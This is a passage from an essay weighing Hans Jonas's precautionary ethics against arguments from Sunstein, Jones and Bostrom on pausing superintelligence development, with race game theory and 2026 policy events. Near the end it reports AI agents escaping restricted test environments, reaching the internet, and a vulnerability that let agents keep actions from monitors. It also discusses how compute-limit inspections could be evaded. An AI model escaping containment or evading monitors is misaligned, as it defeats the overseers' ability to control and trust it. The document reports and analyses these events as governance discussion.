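Suppose *p* is 10 per cent, *r* is 0.1 per cent and the pause lasts ten years. The chance of getting through those ten years is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99 per cent. The two sides are equal when 0.99 × (1 − *q*) = 0.9, which gives a *q* of about 9.1 per cent. Ten years of safety research would have to lower the risk from AI by only about 0.9 percentage points for the pause to be worth it. (A good approximation of the required reduction is (1 − *p*) × *r* × *T*, as long as *r* × *T* is small.)

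The result changes a lot with other numbers, all of them equally invented:

| Risk from AI now (*p*) | Yearly risk that AI would remove (*r*) | Length of pause (*T*) | Risk from AI afterwards (*q*) must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 10 years | 9.1% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 10 years | 9.99% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 50 years | 5.4% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 100 years | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 years | 0.005% |

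If *p* is 10 per cent and *r* is 0.1 per cent, a pause of more than about 105 years lowers humanity's chance of survival even if AI is safe at the end of it. If *p* is only 1 per cent, the threshold falls to about ten years. People who think AI poses a small risk and would remove large dangers therefore have a reason to oppose a long pause, even if they care only about survival.

But an *r* of 0.1 per cent is high, since it amounts to nearly 10 per cent per century and includes only the risk that AI would remove. AI can do little about some dangers, and existing models can already help with others, for example by helping to develop vaccines. The second row uses an *r* of one in 100,000 a year, which is roughly the upper limit for all natural risks to humanity. At that level, almost any progress on safety would justify waiting ten years. AI may also add to other dangers, such as biological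 weapons. If it adds more risk than it removes, *r* is negative and waiting makes people safer in this respect too.

The formula leaves out the dangers of the pause itself. If enforcing the pause carried a 1 per cent chance of a war that ends humanity, safety research would have to lower the risk from AI by about 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.9. And if Belrose is right that a sudden jump at the end of the pause makes AI more dangerous, *q* is larger than *p*, and the pause fails the test unless AI would add to the other dangers. For somebody who puts *p* at around 10 per cent, then, whether the extra time would make AI safer or more dangerous matters much more than the other risks.

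The same reasoning can be used to decide when to end a pause. Another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than roughly *r*. Suppose safety research halves the risk every ten years, starting from 10 per cent. With an *r* of 0.1 per cent, the best time to end the pause is after about 28 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1.4 per cent. Humanity's overall chance of survival would then be about 96 per cent, compared with 90 per cent without a pause. People who want the best odds of survival would therefore end the pause then, but they would have to accept a 1.4 per cent risk that Jonas would have forbidden.

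### Total losses against total losses

A follower of Jonas can dismiss most of the risks that Sunstein has in mind. If nobody may stake humanity's existence, only the risk of another total loss can count against pausing. An unfair advantage for a few AI companies does not count, and on a strict reading neither do delayed cures and lost economic growth. This also answers the objection that precaution leads to paralysis. A rule against every risk would forbid everything, but few actions realistically threaten to end humanity, so a rule against only those actions leaves people free to do nearly everything.

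This reply fails when pausing also endangers humanity's existence. Either option then means staking everything, so the ban forbids both. Jonas allowed a statesman to stake everything to avert the supreme evil, but even if that exception extends to humanity as a whole, either side can appeal to it. People who want to build superintelligence can say they need it to stop an engineered pandemic. People who want to bomb a secret data centre can say that preventing extinction through AI justifies risking nuclear war.

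The exception covers a statesman who has no other way to avert the evil, so both of them would have to show that they have no other way either. Governments have other ways to prevent a pandemic. They can inspect laboratories, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment, and none of this requires superintelligence. As long as such measures work reasonably well, nobody can claim that they must build superintelligence to avert the pandemic. Similarly, a government that threatens airstrikes would have to show that inspections and sanctions could not have stopped the data centre.

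The worldwide tyranny that Belrose warns a pause could bring would also count as a total loss if it were permanent, because Jonas wanted to protect humanity's essence as well as its existence. But the danger also has to be realistic, and international inspectors have monitored nuclear material for decades without becoming a world government, although inspecting chips might require more intrusive methods. Tyranny is also a danger without a pause, since a government with a sufficiently capable AI might never lose power. It is hard to say whether a pause would make permanent tyranny more or less likely.

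Often the safer alternatives will only partly work. People then have to compare how much danger remains with each option, and Jonas's rule doesn't help them, because it was meant to make such comparisons unnecessary. His followers could amend the rule so that, when every option puts humanity at stake, they choose the one with the best chance of survival and still refuse to trade any of that chance for money, comfort or progress. This would keep Jonas's conviction that existence comes before improvement, but they would have to use the formula above, with its uncertain numbers, and give up his claim that the mere possibility of disaster settles the matter.

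### Can frightened people judge the odds?

People have to supply those numbers, and Sunstein thinks frightened people are bad at it. Jonas is especially open to this objection because he wanted people to cultivate fear.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) lists five habits of mind that make the principle look more helpful than it is. People dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. They wrongly believe that nature is benign. They pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than to others, such as heat waves. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. They also overlook the side effects of the regulation they want. In *Laws of Fear*, he adds that politicians and interest groups exploit these habits.

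Jonas's method encourages at least two of them. It relies on strong feeling, and according to Sunstein, people who feel strongly tend to focus on the worst case and neglect its probability. Jonas's view that evolution has made human beings sacrosanct also comes close to believing that nature is benign. The defence that this fear only reveals what people value became weaker once Jonas's ban needed a threshold of evidence, because anyone who has to decide whether a threat is realistic, or which option gives humanity the best chance, needs a sober view of the odds.

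Other habits on the list can make people fear AI too little. Nobody remembers an extinction, so it does not come to mind as easily as a plane crash. Sunstein also describes how people who discuss a danger with like-minded people often end up with more extreme views. This could happen to alignment researchers, many of whom know one another, but it could equally happen to employees of an AI company who reassure each other every day. The employees also have a financial reason to believe the reassurance.

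The philosopher Huw Price thinks that too little concern is the more serious mistake in the AI debate. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, starts from a rule that people in hazardous occupations take for granted: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one per cent chance is low enough to ignore for rain, but not for a plane crash. Price finds that even well-qualified commentators on AI neglect this rule, for instance by treating "unlikely" as if it meant "not worth worrying about".

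Sunstein's list can explain why somebody is afraid, but it can't show that the fear is mistaken. A passenger who thinks every plane is about to crash will sometimes be on one with a faulty engine, and the way to find out is to inspect the engine. Sunstein would agree, since he wants governments to dispel baseless fears with science and to act on serious dangers even when the public is calm.

Fear can also do harm through the law. New Humanist warns that a panic about superintelligence could lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and rushed laws that outlast the panic. It mentions a 2024 report that proposed worldwide monitoring of the computing power used to train advanced models, but conceded that this could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. The magazine therefore calls for any restrictions to be open to challenge in court and to public debate, and it faults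 the European Union's AI Act for having no firm expiry date to force a rethink.

A compulsory review would suit Jonas better than an expiry date, because a ban with an expiry date would lapse on that day whether or not the danger had passed. The law could require the government to publish its evidence every two years, and a court could lift the ban if there was no longer a realistic threat. This would stop officials from keeping their powers merely because of past fears, without letting developers resume just because everyone had grown tired of waiting.

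## Do the benefits of AI justify taking the risk?

Comparing humanity's chances of survival with and without a pause leaves out the individuals who would die during the pause. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent most of these deaths, a pause of a few years would lead to more deaths than any war in history. Faster growth would save lives too, since people in poor countries often die of things that money can prevent. Jonas objected to gambling with other people's lives, but the people who die waiting for a cure would not have consented to the pause either. Henriques thinks that a mistaken pause only delays the benefits, but a patient with two years to live would die if the delay meant that a cure took three years to arrive.

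This objection also has a political form. In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" as a rival to the precautionary principle. He argued that people should be free to innovate, and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should account for the harm the restriction would do, including the benefits people would miss. The investor Marc Andreessen went much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He called the precautionary principle deeply immoral and wrote that letting people die by holding back an AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder".

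More is right that the missed benefits count, but anyone who counts the deaths AI might prevent must also count those it might cause. With about 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. A one-year pause that lowered the risk by one point would therefore save more people alive today, on average, than would die because of the delay, even if AI would have prevented every death on Earth from its first day.

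### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when a society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everybody. He set out two models in an earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). In the simpler one, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figures.

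To compare the two, he needs a price for a year of life. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10 per cent of a year's consumption, at a cost of 1 per cent of six years' consumption, which is 6 per cent. It is worth continuing. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and society should stop when

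*δ* × *v* = *g*

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. With these numbers, it should stop when *v* reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the cost is already 12 per cent at the start, so society should never begin.

How soon *v* rises from 6 to 10, the stopping point, depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called *γ* (gamma). When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. *v* then reaches 10 only after 40 years of AI, when people are 55 times as rich, and the total risk over those years is about 33 per cent. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before. *v* then reaches 10 after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer, and the total risk is 4 per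 cent.

The answer changes so sharply because well-being has a ceiling when *γ* is 2. If death counts as 0 and an average American's present life as 6, no amount of wealth can raise that life above 7. Poorer people have more to gain. Somebody who consumes half as much as the average American has a *v* of only 2.5, so they would want to use an AI with a yearly risk of 2 per cent, although the average American would not. Jones also concludes that poor people have more reason to take the gamble than rich people do.

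His second model has a single risk, which people take once, at the moment they adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. AI raises growth to 10 per cent or, in an extreme case, makes consumption infinite at once. It may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest extinction risk worth accepting is then:

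| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than wealth. Jones discounts future well-being by 1 per cent a year on top of the 1 per cent death rate, so a constant well-being of 1 a year has a total value of 1/0.02 = 50. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 25 per cent chance of losing it all reduces the expected value to 50, the value of the life people already have. Longer lives therefore account for most of the 27 to 30 per cent.

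If AI brings only wealth, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk, and the risk they accept approaches zero as they stop discounting the future. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too.

That result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. In Jones's world without AI, the death rate stays at 1 per cent forever, but medicine would presumably improve over the centuries anyway. If people can have the longer lives later and more safely, they should not accept a 90 per cent chance of extinction to have them now. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to allow for pauses. His first published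 results contained a coding error, and after correcting the code in August 2025 he found that pausing is the best policy in some cases where he had missed it.

Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. He notes that many people would disagree. Jonas certainly would have, because if 10 per cent of people died, the rest could mourn them and rebuild, whereas extinction would leave no one to do so.

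### Bostrom's operation

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people already alive count (a person-affecting view). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without surgery. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for little gain.

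His first calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, he supposes, could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

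which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. According to the tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is eight months, which also brings it to about 19 per cent. At that level, another year of research would lower the risk by just under two percentage points, too little in Bostrom's model to make up for the people who would die in that year. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the best time to launch is immediately.

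Bostrom then calculates that somebody who values next year's well-being 3 per cent less than this year's should wait 2.6 years instead of eight months in the 20 per cent case, and should never launch if the risk is 50 per cent and research does nothing to lower it. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until people can build such a system, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

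He says that none of this implies a particular policy, but readers have inferred one. In *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) heads a summary of the paper "so we should go for it". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, also reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom's calculation overstates how many people would die during a short pause. He converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75 per cent of the population a year. Most people die in old age, so about 8 per cent of the people now alive would die over a ten-year pause, compared with 22 per cent in the model. With the real death rate in Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 6 or 7 per cent. For an AI that started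 at 20 per cent, that would take roughly ten years instead of eight months.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, other readers object that Bostrom leaves out things that matter. One commenter points out that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, for instance, and do not want the world to end. Another notes that Bostrom omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

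Bostrom had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity spreads through space, its future could contain so many people that every second of delay in getting there would prevent an enormous number of potential lives. Extinction would prevent all of them, though, while a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1 per cent of that future, because the stars will last for billions of years. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

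The best delay therefore ranges from months to millions of years, depending mostly on whose lives one counts. Jonas's position is at neither end of this range, because he thought nobody has the right to take this gamble, no matter how many lives it might benefit.

### Progress as an optional goal

Long before anyone argued that delaying AI would lose lives, Jonas considered the same argument about medicine. In *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969), he discussed whether society may call on people to take part in medical research because the results could save others. He answered that progress is "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment", and that there is nothing sacred about its tempo. In his view, slower progress against disease is terrible for people whose illness remains incurable, but it does not threaten society, whereas a ruthless pursuit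 of progress could, by destroying moral values without which the progress would not be worth having.

Jonas's argument therefore implies that nobody has a duty to take part in an experiment for the sake of progress, according to the summary in Queensborough Community College's *Human Experimentation*. He made an exception for widespread medical emergencies, as Fethe (1993) explains in *Beyond voluntary consent*. He also wanted researchers to look first for volunteers who understood the project and identified with its goals, starting with themselves.

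The essay applies uncomfortably well to superintelligence. Launching a superintelligence would be an experiment on everybody, and nobody could opt out. The developers identify most with the project, but they cannot volunteer to bear the risk alone.

However, the essay mainly concerns what individuals owe to medical progress. A healthy woman may refuse to test a new drug, but that does not mean a government may stop other people from developing it. To justify such a ban, Jonas needs his later rule that nobody may risk everything other people have for the sake of an improvement, and that rule applies only if curing people counts as an improvement.

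### Improvement or rescue?

A cure for leukaemia would rescue patients from death, so they could reasonably claim Jonas's exception for risks taken to avert the greatest evil. Bostrom extends this argument to everyone, because ageing will kill anyone who doesn't die of something else first.

But people have always died and others have taken their place, so mortality at its usual rate doesn't endanger humanity, which is what Jonas most wanted to protect. He also doubted that abolishing death would be an improvement. In his 1973 essay he observed that a world without death would have to be almost without births, and so without young people who see everything for the first time. He thought people might need a limit to their lives to make their days count.

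These doubts about immortality do not answer a parent whose child has a brain tumour, but they are a stronger objection to the figure of 1,400 years. Most of the risk that is acceptable in Bostrom's first calculation depends on this huge extension of life, which is hard to describe as rescue. With only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 33 per cent, and people now regard even some of those years as a bonus.

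The comparison with surgery also leaves out the problem of consent. A heart patient decides about his own operation, and a hospital may not force a dangerous one on him to help another patient. But launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk. An 80-year-old may have no other chance of a longer life, while a 20-year-old could wait decades for researchers to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom himself says that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch. Launching when it suits them would therefore expose young people to a danger they had good reason to avoid.

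The old could reply that waiting sacrifices them to protect the young. This reply has some force, but most people think it is worse to put somebody in mortal danger than to fail to save somebody already in it. This gives Jonas's followers a reason to accept some deaths from delay. They still can't ignore those deaths, especially if they follow Sève in basing the duty to future people on the ordinary duty to help a person in danger, because that duty also covers people who are dying now.

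### Living people and possible people

A critic may still say that Jonas lets real people die for the sake of people who may never exist. This is true in the extreme case where everyone alive agrees to the gamble. Jonas would still forbid it, but it is much harder to justify refusing a dying patient on the grounds that there ought to be human beings than on the grounds that the gamble could kill her neighbours.

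No such agreement exists, and extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people alive today. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, the expected death toll is 820 million, about as many people as now die of all causes in 13 years. Someone who cares only about people alive today therefore has a strong reason to wait while the risk is large and researchers are still lowering it.

This reason gets weaker as the risk falls. Suppose the risk is down to 1 per cent and each further year of research would remove a tenth of it. Waiting another year would then save 8 million lives on average. If AI would prevent even a quarter of the year's 62 million deaths, waiting would lose more lives than it saved. Jonas's ban would still apply as long as the threat was realistic, but a defender would have to appeal to the lack of consent or to future generations. The objection from benefits is then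 strong, and I don't think Jonas has an answer that would satisfy someone who counts only people alive today.

### Was Jonas a technophobe?

Some readers would say the ban remains strict even then because Jonas disliked technology, as Gérard Lebrun's charge of technophobia implies. Oliveira (2022), in *Para uma ethical turn da tecnologia* ("Towards an Ethical Turn in Technology"), argues that Jonas was not technophobic, defining technophobia as an aversion to technological development itself and not merely a fear of particular machines. Jonas objected to the claim that technology should be free of ethical limits, and he thought scientists had a responsibility to serve ends that promote life as well as a duty to refrain from dangerous work.

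Oliveira also points out that Jonas's method depends on technology. People cannot foresee the distant effects of their actions without science, computer models and, in Oliveira's view, artificial intelligence. A follower of Jonas who halted all AI research would therefore lose one of the tools for judging which other technologies to halt.

Oliveira's explanation of Lebrun's mistake is less convincing. He thinks Lebrun confused an ethical restraint that comes from within technology with a paralysing power imposed from outside, and he notes that Jonas wrote of "voluntary brakes". But Oliveira also quotes Jonas's call to bring the gallop of technology under "extratechnological control", which sounds like control from outside. The difference matters for AI because a company can choose to delay its own model, whereas a moratorium would force it to by law. If Jonas accepted only voluntary restraint,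 his argument would give little support to people who want a government to stop all the companies at once.

Oliveira is right to reject the label, since someone who hated technology would be unlikely to make an exception for medical emergencies or ask scientists to pursue research that promotes life. But defending Jonas's attitude against Lebrun's charge does not answer the objection from benefits, because a person can like technology and still adopt a rule that gives its benefits too little weight. The people who might die during a pause need to know whether Jonas's rule is right.

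### What could less capable AI do in the meantime?

If weaker systems could provide most of the medical benefits, far fewer people would die because of a pause. As Jones notes, researchers already use AI to look for new drugs and read medical images. None of this requires superintelligence, and a pause on frontier training need not stop it. Based on Jones's figures, the medicine also seems to be the main benefit people should worry about losing. When *γ* is 2 or more, extra growth justifies little risk, but longer lives can justify a great deal. Specialised AI is also more obviously suited to biology than to doubling the economy every seven years.

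Bostrom doubts that systems short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then take years to reach enough people to matter worldwide. But cures designed by a superintelligence would also need testing, manufacture and distribution, unless it could predict their effects so well that trials became unnecessary. His basic model leaves out this delay by assuming that the death rate falls as soon as the AI is launched. The need for trials is therefore a reason to expect slow progress from any kind of AI, and only partly a reason to prefer the most powerful kind.

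He agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would change the best launch date considerably. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they could postpone AGI for 50 years and face about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten. In the LessWrong discussion, he adds that AI might speed up such medicine before it reaches superintelligence, which he considers another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. A commenter complains that the paper treats anti-ageing medicine as a side calculation when it is the most reasonable other way to save the same people.

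Specialised AI would strengthen the case for waiting even if it only halved the death rate in Bostrom's simple model, from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent a year. If research again removes a tenth of the risk each year, people following his formula would wait about six years longer and launch superintelligence at a risk of 10 per cent instead of 19. Governments that impose a pause therefore have a good reason to spend heavily on medical AI during it. The medical models would need safeguards against misuse too.

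Nobody knows how much specialised AI tools could achieve. They may find treatments for many diseases and still fail to slow ageing, which might require a much better scientist than any person or current machine. Jonas's rule permits trying these tools, and the results would show how much people were giving up by delaying superintelligence. If twenty years of well-funded medical AI left death rates almost unchanged, people with fatal illnesses would have a much stronger case for calling superintelligence a rescue.

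## Can a pause work while companies and states compete?

Jones and Bostrom ask when society should stop or launch an AI, but nobody decides for society as a whole. Companies in several countries train frontier models, and one that stops may only let another take the lead. Some critics oppose a pause because they expect it to collapse, without denying that it would be wise. Whether it would collapse depends on what the competitors care about and how much they can find out about each other.

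### Two kinds of race

Suppose two companies or countries, A and B, must each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning is worth 100 (all numbers here are invented). If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. If both pause, they share the benefits of slower and safer development, also worth 50 to each. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Racing also risks a disaster that would destroy both, with a probability of 8 per cent if one races and 10 per cent if both do.

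Each side subtracts its expected loss from the disaster. If both count the disaster as a loss of 250, the expected loss is 20 when one side races and 25 when both do. In the table, A's result comes first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | −20, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, −20 | 25, 25 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (80 rather than 50) or races (25 rather than −20). The same is true of B, so both race and get 25, although each would get 50 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

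Now suppose both sides count the disaster as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss rises to 80 when one side races and 100 when both do:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | −80, 20 |
| **A races** | 20, −80 | −50, −50 |

If B pauses, A now does best to pause. If B races, A still does best to race, because −50 is better than −80. This is an assurance game, in which each side will pause if the other does. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to pause.

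In an assurance game, a treaty mainly has to let each side check that the other has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, it must also penalize cheating, because A would race even if it were certain that B had paused. Racing alone brings A 30 more than pausing does, so a penalty of 40 would remove the temptation if it were sure to be imposed. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 60.

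Jonas's argument could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because it gives people a reason not to weigh the disaster like any other loss. But both sides have to accept the argument. If A counts the disaster as a loss of 1,000 and B counts it as a loss of 250, B will race whatever A does. A can predict this, so A will race too.

A strict follower of Jonas would go further and pause alone. If A counts the disaster as a loss of 5,000, it gets −400 by pausing while B races and −450 by joining in, because a second racer adds two percentage points to the risk. That result holds only if A's joining raises the risk. A developer more careful than its rivals may believe that it makes the race safer. If the risk were 8 per cent with B racing alone but 7 per cent with both racing, A would do better to race however terrible it thought the disaster was. Every company can believe that it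 is the most careful, but most of them would be wrong. Jonas's exception for averting the supreme evil would also require A to show that it had no safer way to lower the risk, such as working for an agreement.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think developers who fear superintelligence but build it anyway are stuck in this sort of collective action problem. They cite Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. If he means it, he is in an assurance game. But the claim is also convenient for a competitor, and nobody can test it until the others offer to stop.

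### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic thus kept the commitment only for cases in which it is far enough ahead to lose little by waiting. We can't tell from this change which game Anthropic thinks it is playing, because in both games a company that expects its rivals to race will race too.

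Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some work that summer, after their agents broke into other organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

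OpenAI has also ended its September pause, which followed another escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test its defences, and some of them escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company says it fixed these weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use undetected by its monitors.

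These pauses show that companies can sometimes stop despite competition. A company in the prisoner's dilemma above would not have stopped even for a day. But a company loses little by stopping for 11 days, and OpenAI had its own reasons to keep its agents from attacking other people's computers. OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though it hoped to continue training the same base model. No company has yet given up a year's progress while its rivals carried on.

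The September pause also shows how hard it is for outsiders to know what a developer is doing. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed on 1 October, so a rival that had also paused and relied on OpenAI's announcements could have lost three weeks. The day before that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research had reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, they had not verified this. If researchers with a company's cooperation can't yet confirm its repairs, a foreign government would find it much harder to confirm that the company had stopped training.

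### What the governments did

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment. It also does not limit how fast companies may develop AI.

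A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks would begin by November. Their American name, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, suggests more than the two countries agreed to. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese statement refers only to a dialogue on AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

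Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, explained the purpose of the talks on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said nobody should have illusions about their differences. In September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

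Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the risks of AI and always keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. On the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

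Accounts differ on what the presidents agreed to. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they settled on "minimum guardrails" without saying what those are, while The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found promises of cooperation but no major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans to take part in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would be a useful rule for armies, but it doesn't apply to training AI models.

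None of these agreements would stop or slow a training run. The incident channel could still help, because countries in an assurance game need to learn to believe what the other side tells them. Xi's appeal for coordination is weaker evidence of what China would do. The country that is behind in a race has a good reason to want everyone to slow down, even if it doesn't fear the shared risk. For the same reason, the United States would lose more from a pause than China would. The tables above leave this out because they treat A and B alike.

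### How states could enforce a halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, describe a binding halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). States would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development on demand. If they used it, the halt would last until researchers had justified confidence that development could continue without catastrophic risk, which might take decades.

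Scher and Abecassis's draft agreement shows how this could work. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the House bill. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is strict enough to rule out training another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, although people could go on using existing models.

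The coalition would enforce the limit by controlling chips. Frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few firms can make. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would also track each new chip from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to check whether the chips were training a new model or only running an old one. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

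Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. If each did 10¹⁵ operations a second continuously, they would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Two hidden groups of 16 working together could reach it in one year, so a determined cheat with a million dollars might get past the limit. At present this would produce only a model trained with a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. But researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations, so a run of that size could become dangerous later.

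The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. It would prohibit work on algorithms that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to find violations. The research restrictions are likely to be the weakest part of the system, because inspectors can't detect a new idea by its electricity use, as they can a data centre.

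Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them, then economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, the coalition would disrupt the forbidden project. The coalition has to include nearly every country because a partial halt would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pact between the two countries alone perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

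Such penalties could work against a smaller country, but they would be much less effective against the United States or China, because no one else is strong enough to punish them. If either broke the agreement, the other could do little except start racing again. The agreement could therefore force most of the world to comply, but it would depend on the United States and China already being in an assurance game, in which each fears superintelligence enough to keep its promises as long as the other does. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. They also warn that delay makes verification harder, because chips will spread and fewer of them may be needed to build advanced AI.

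Urs Gasser, who works on the governance of digital technology at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), dismissed the idea of a pause within days of the 2023 letter. In the TUM interview *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), he said it would be impossible to enforce a global moratorium and to put the letter's regulations in place within six months. He would rather set clear red lines for uses that society doesn't want, require risk management from development through to use, and have independent experts audit the systems. The requirements would become stricter as the potential harm increased.

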